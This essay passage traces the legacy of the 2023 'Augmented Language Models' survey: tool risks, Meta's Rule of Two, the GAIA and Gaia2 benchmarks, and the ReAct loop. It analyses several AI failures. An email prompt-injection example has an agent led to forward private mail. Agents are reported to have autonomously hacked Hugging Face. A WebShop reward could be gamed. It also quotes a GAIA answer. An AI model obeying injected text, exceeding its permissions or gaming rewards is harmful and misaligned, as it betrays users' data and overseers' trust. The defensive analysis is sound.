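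The sums are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The child and the model receive similar amounts of raw data, so the argument depends on what the data contains. LeCun may be right in his underlying claim that much of common sense never gets written down, but bytes are a poor measure of common sense, since a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes and learns very little. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop human-level intelligence, although they can learn from touch, hearing and movement. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on nothing but text, and many current agents also learn from the results of their actions through reinforcement learning.

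*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, gives a more scholarly reply to LeCun's general position. It presents his view as the claim that language models that predict one token after another lack world models in principle, and treats this as a question for experiments. It compares the question to an older one about animals. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which suggested that they had a mental map of it. The survey finds evidence both for and against world models in language models, mostly from tests of spatial understanding, and calls the matter contested. These mixed results weaken the claim that such models lack world models in principle, but they give developers little reassurance about an agent whose mistakes can't be undone.

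### Tools that fetch and tools that act

In February 2023, Mialon and colleagues first warned about misplaced trust. An answer may look more authoritative because the model used a tool, even though many such answers will still be wrong. They expected this to get worse as models reasoned more like people, because mistakes would be harder to notice. In June they added that the same qualities could make fake news and conspiracy theories more convincing, but that using safe and trusted sources should make answers more factual and less toxic.

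They also distinguished passive tools, which collect information and add it to the model's context, from active tools, such as a search engine the model controls. Active tools let the model act on the virtual or physical world "without human validation in the loop", which allows many more kinds of harm.

The survey uses web search as an example of acting. There is a good reason to call a search active, although the survey doesn't give it: a search also sends information out. If an agent with access to medical records searches for a patient's name and diagnosis, the search company receives both. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, addresses this risk. It suggests that a travel assistant with access to private information should visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has made up itself.

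The survey's definition of an active tool also combines two separate questions: whether the tool can change something and whether a person checks first. For example, a payment tool that waits for the user's approval can change the world, but only after a person checks, so it is neither passive nor active under the survey's definitions. It would be clearer to classify tools by their effects and then decide which effects need approval.

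A bigger problem is that a passive tool can make an active one dangerous. If an agent can both read and send a user's email, a spam message could contain instructions to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The agent's own instructions and the spam are both text in its context, so the model may follow the spam. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Meta described it as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models.

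The survey warns that much of the web is false, but it doesn't discuss prompt injection, in which text such as a web page is written to take control of the model reading it. The programmer Simon Willison had already named the attack in September 2022, although few agents could yet do much damage.

Meta's rule looks at the combination of abilities instead of judging each tool separately. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

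- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The email attack requires an agent that can read messages from untrusted senders, access private data, and send email. The developer could stop the attack by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having the user approve each draft. An agent that needs all three abilities should not run autonomously, and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

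The rule is sensible but limited. Meta acknowledged that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also makes agents less useful, since many people want an assistant that handles email from strangers without supervision.

### App stores and control

In the June version, Mialon and colleagues predicted that small organisations and perhaps individuals would be able to adapt models into agents, and that a market of specialised and personalised agents might follow. They also predicted "a new breed of app store" with apps built for models to use.

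The app store forecast was right, but less far-sighted than it looks, because it is missing from the February 2023 version and OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March, before the June version came out. OpenAI has since added an app directory to ChatGPT. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is perhaps more important. It standardizes how tools are described to a model and how the model calls them, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every pair of model and tool. This is close to the survey's suggestion that documentation or rules for software interfaces could make apps usable by models.

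Making tools easy to connect creates risk, because each new tool may give an agent the one property whose absence had made it safer. Meta warned that "blindly connecting agents to new tools can be a recipe for disaster". It suggested that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so that software could block a risky combination or ask for approval.

Mialon and colleagues warned that this new ecosystem might speed up research and its applications while "making its control even more uncertain". In context, this more likely means that research and its uses would be harder to govern once many small developers were involved, not that agents would escape human control.

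One of the best-known failures since then came from OpenAI, a very large developer. In July 2026, its agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). It was one of a string of incidents that year. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep software away from other systems.

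LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would prevent many such incidents. But even if the agents did what they were asked, the problem remains, because a request rarely lists everything an agent must not do. An agent can pursue its given goal by means nobody wanted, or pursue a slightly different goal because its training rewarded the wrong thing.

The survey contains a small example of how that second failure could arise, although it doesn't present it as a risk. In WebShop, the simulated store, the reward depends on how closely the purchased item's description matches the shopping instruction. A model could therefore earn a high reward by buying a product that has the right words in its description but that the shopper would return. Mialon and colleagues discussed how to train models on rewards like this, but not what an agent might do if pursuing the reward conflicted with the user's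 wishes.

Companies that deploy agents now face this as a practical question of permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face incident, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. It tells security teams to check who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

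## How far did the survey shape later work on agents?

The survey's influence is easiest to trace in the later work of two of its authors. Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom created two tests for AI agents, and Scialom led the later stages of training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open models. There is much less evidence of influence outside Meta. Other researchers had published the loop that most agents run on before the survey appeared, and OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT only weeks after it.

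### From Toolformer to Llama 3

In the July 2024 interview with Latent Space, Scialom described Toolformer and the survey as part of the same line of work, one that anyone trying to build Jarvis, the AI butler in the *Iron Man* films, would end up pursuing. Toolformer wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a user couldn't ask it to research a question and report back. Scialom said this limited Toolformer's future and was a reason for working on Llama 2 and then Llama 3.

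That is probably a fair account of Scialom's own motives, but it is a poor explanation of why Llama 2 exists. Meta's leadership wanted a rival to ChatGPT and made the project one of its main priorities, so Meta would almost certainly have trained a chat model without the survey.

The researchers' interest in tools may have had more effect on what Meta's later models could do. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, to use Brave Search, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and a Python interpreter. The model can make several calls at once, use one call inside another, and keep calling tools over several turns of a conversation, none of which Toolformer could do. It can also use a new tool from a description alone, whereas Toolformer needed further training for each tool. Still, ChatGPT had offered plugins for more than a year by then, so Meta had a commercial reason to add tool use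 regardless of who ran the training.

Scialom also drew an idea about training data from the survey. A model that rewrites existing text to make new training data adds little that its weights don't already contain, but a model with a calculator can discover that it was wrong. In Scialom's toy example, the model expects 10 + 10 to be 20 and checks. If the calculator gives a different answer, developers can train the model on the corrected sum, so the tool improves the weights as well as the context. Scialom presented this as a future direction and said it was not how Meta had trained Llama 3. The Llama 3 team did something similar for code, running programs that the model had written and using the results to make training data.

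### GAIA, a test of reading and reasoning

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in November 2023, offered a way to measure how well language models with tools work as general assistants. Three of its six authors, Mialon, LeCun and Scialom, had co-written the survey. *GAIA* cites the survey in its opening paragraph for the point that developers can augment language models with web browsers and code interpreters.

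GAIA has 466 questions that are easy for people to understand but tedious to answer. One of the hardest starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The task is to name the member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group who had spent the least time in space by August 2023, leaving out those who never flew, and to give that time in minutes. An assistant has to find the picture, identify the astronaut, look up the group, compare flight records and convert the shortest time to minutes. The correct answer is "White; 5876".

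The questions come in three levels, based on how the people who wrote them found the answers:

- Level 1 takes at most about five steps and usually no more than one tool.
- Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 may take any number of steps and tools.

Every GAIA question has one short correct answer. A program compares it with the assistant's answer, allowing for small differences in format, and gives no partial credit. This makes grading easy and avoids relying on another model's judgement, but GAIA can't include tasks with more than one good answer, such as planning a holiday.

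People scored 92%, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. If anything, the 15% overstates GPT-4's ability, because a person picked the plugins to suit each question. AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, gave disappointing results even compared with GPT-4 without plugins. So in late 2023, putting a strong model in a loop with tools wasn't enough to make a good assistant.

Agents improved quickly after that. Scialom told Latent Space in 2024 that GPT-4 alone solved at most about 5% of Level 1, while agents built around it solved up to 60%. Agents built around the older GPT-3.5 had scored close to zero. Scialom called this a "gap of intelligence", meaning that a model has to follow long instructions well before tools help it much. I think this is a reason not to give ideas about augmentation too much credit for what followed, since much of the progress came from better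 underlying models.

Systems now score higher than they did in 2023. The top entry on the *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, scores 93.36% on the test questions, slightly above the human figure. The comparison slightly favours the system, because a developer can submit successive versions, and this entry's name ends in "v22". Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, also lists an NVIDIA system at 90.37%, in which a model with 8 billion parameters passes tasks to specialised tools and to much larger models. The survey's broad definition of a tool covers those larger models too.

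GAIA's organisers keep 300 answers private and published the rest so that developers could check their work. Bing has indexed some of the published answers and shown them in search results. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's study of its own agent, warns that an agent with web search could retrieve them, and reports that a contamination check flagged messages matching two GAIA questions. The leaderboard no longer accepts results on the public questions because they were "no longer informative". Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* uses those public questions, so its scores should be treated with more caution than scores on the private ones.

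Leaks probably explain only a small part of the rise. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in six medical benchmarks and found that it raised scores by up to 4%. The study didn't test GAIA, but an effect of that size couldn't explain a rise from 15% to 93%. Agents also can't look up answers that nobody has published.

Researchers outside Meta widely use GAIA. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (August 2026) still uses it as a main test of research agents. This adoption is the best argument that the survey had an effect beyond its authors' own work, although the effect is indirect. People use GAIA because its questions are clear and its answers are easy to grade, and they can do so without having read the survey.

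### Gaia2, a phone that doesn't wait

GAIA hardly tests acting in the survey's sense. An assistant has to click through websites but never has to post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left such actions out because testing them on real websites without spamming anyone would have taken more care.

*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap with a simulation. Mialon and Scialom were two of the paper's four lead authors. Meta released the platform, Agents Research Environments, in September 2025 with a benchmark called Gaia2. Gaia2 takes place on a simulated phone whose 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a cab service, give the agent 101 tools. It has 800 separate scenarios, plus 320 variations that add faults and distractions or replace the apps with other agents.

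In one example, a user has the agent ask the user's mother for the family's streaming password, then tells it to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent asked in the chat app, so it looks for the reply there, but the mother replies by email. The agent has to notice the email, stop searching the chats and forward the password.

The phone's clock keeps running while the agent thinks. If a user asks for a cab to be ordered if colleagues haven't replied within three minutes, an agent that thinks for five minutes will order it too late, however good its reasoning.

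Software grades each run by comparing every action that changes something against a list prepared by human annotators. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge whether the wording of a message is close enough. It also checks the order and timing of the actions. The agent can read anything without penalty. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this method matched their labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself.

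Checking each action catches mistakes that a check of the final state would miss. If an agent puts a meeting in the wrong place and then corrects it, the calendar ends up right, but other people may already have seen the wrong entry. However, the method assumes that only one set of actions is right, so an agent fails if it sends a good message through an app other than the expected one.

GPT-5, set to its highest level of reasoning, had the best result at publication. It solved 42% of scenarios at pass@1, meaning on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Its scores varied enormously between types of task:

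| Type of task | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Search: find facts across apps | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Execution: make many changes | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| Ambiguity: notice unclear or impossible requests | 51.9% | 24.2% |
| Adaptability: respond to changes | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Noise: cope with faults and distractions | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| Agent2Agent: work through other agents | 17.9% | 27.9% |
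| Time: act at the right moment | 0.0% | 8.1% |

GPT-5 often chose the right actions but scored 0% on timing, mostly because it took too long. When Andrews and colleagues counted every action as taking one second, however long the model really took, its score rose to 34.4%.

When Froger, Andrews and colleagues presented the benchmark in *GAIA2* (2026) at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2026, the best score they reported was still 42%. As of June, GPT-5 remained first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*. The ranking is a poor guide to current agents, because Meta submitted all 16 entries itself and the newest dates from September 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark's creators had expected rapid progress, so the best agents today would very likely score above 42%. Researchers elsewhere do use the platform. For example, *Experiential Reflective Learning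 for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to test whether agents can learn from their own past attempts.

Latent Space had expected agents to be a big focus of Meta's Llama 4, but Llama 4 Maverick did badly on Gaia2, scoring 7.4%, the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Employing some of the researchers who wrote the survey evidently didn't give Meta a lasting lead in building agents.

Gaia2 continues some of the survey's themes. Its tools are either "read" tools, which only look things up, or "write" tools, which change something, much like the survey's passive and active tools. The survey also proposed penalizing a model for its tool calls during training, and Andrews and colleagues want benchmarks to report success per dollar. But their paper cites GAIA and not the survey. Programmers have long separated reading from writing, and by 2025 anyone paying for agents had a reason to care about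 cost. The shared authors make a connection plausible, but they don't show that Gaia2 would have been different without the survey.

### The loop that agents run on

Most agents use a method that came from ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, four months before the survey. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In the survey, Mialon and colleagues described ReAct as one prompting method among many, in which the model could take three actions. It could search Wikipedia, look something up on a page, or finish with an answer.

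Wang and colleagues write the loop as

$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $H_{t-1}$ is the history, which consists of the question and all earlier thoughts, actions and results. The model $\pi$ uses that history to produce the next thought $\tau_t$ and action $a_t$. Software carries out the action and adds its result to the history. The survey's central idea, that reasoning and tools both work by improving the context, is a good explanation of why this helps. But people built agents with ReAct without needing that explanation.

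Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most agents were still models in a ReAct loop. They used such a loop themselves to test models on Gaia2, but argued that developers should move beyond it because it is designed as if the world paused between seeing and acting. Replacing the loop may not be enough to raise scores, though. When Froger and colleagues let models call several tools in parallel, the agents could finish faster and use fewer tokens, but they didn't score higher.

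ReAct also had a more direct link to later theory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an influential framework for describing agents, shares two of its four authors, Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, with ReAct. Any resemblance between that framework and the survey could easily come from earlier work that both drew on.

The same caution applies to Anthropic, which in December 2024 described the basic building block of agents as an "augmented LLM", a language model with retrieval, tools and memory. The term closely resembles the survey's, but Anthropic may have arrived at it independently. Researchers were already calling models that look up documents "retrieval-augmented" before the survey, and extending the word to other tools is an obvious step. Showing that the term came from the survey would take a citation or an account from someone involved.

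### Why "agent" won

Within months of the survey's publication, researchers were settling on the word "agent". Two large surveys from August and September 2023 were titled *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* and *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*. The word had a long history in AI, and "Augmented Language Models: a Survey" had used it in its prediction of what augmented models would become.

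The term "augmented language model" was probably too broad to compete with narrower ones such as "reasoning model", "retrieval-augmented generation" and "agent". It covers a model that writes out its working, a model with a calculator, a chatbot that looks up documents and a system that manages someone's email. A developer choosing between these needs to know which one is being described, and the narrower terms make that clear.

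The word "augmented" also implies that a plain language model is the normal case. That was true in February 2023, but the contrast stopped being useful once companies began selling models with search, code execution and reasoning built in. "Agent" describes what a system does for its user, which matters more to most people than whether its abilities come from the model's weights or an added tool.

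Even the survey's authors later used other names for augmented language models. The GAIA paper is about "assistants" and the Gaia2 paper is about "agents", though GAIA's leaderboard still describes the systems it tests as "LLMs with augmented capabilities due to added tooling".
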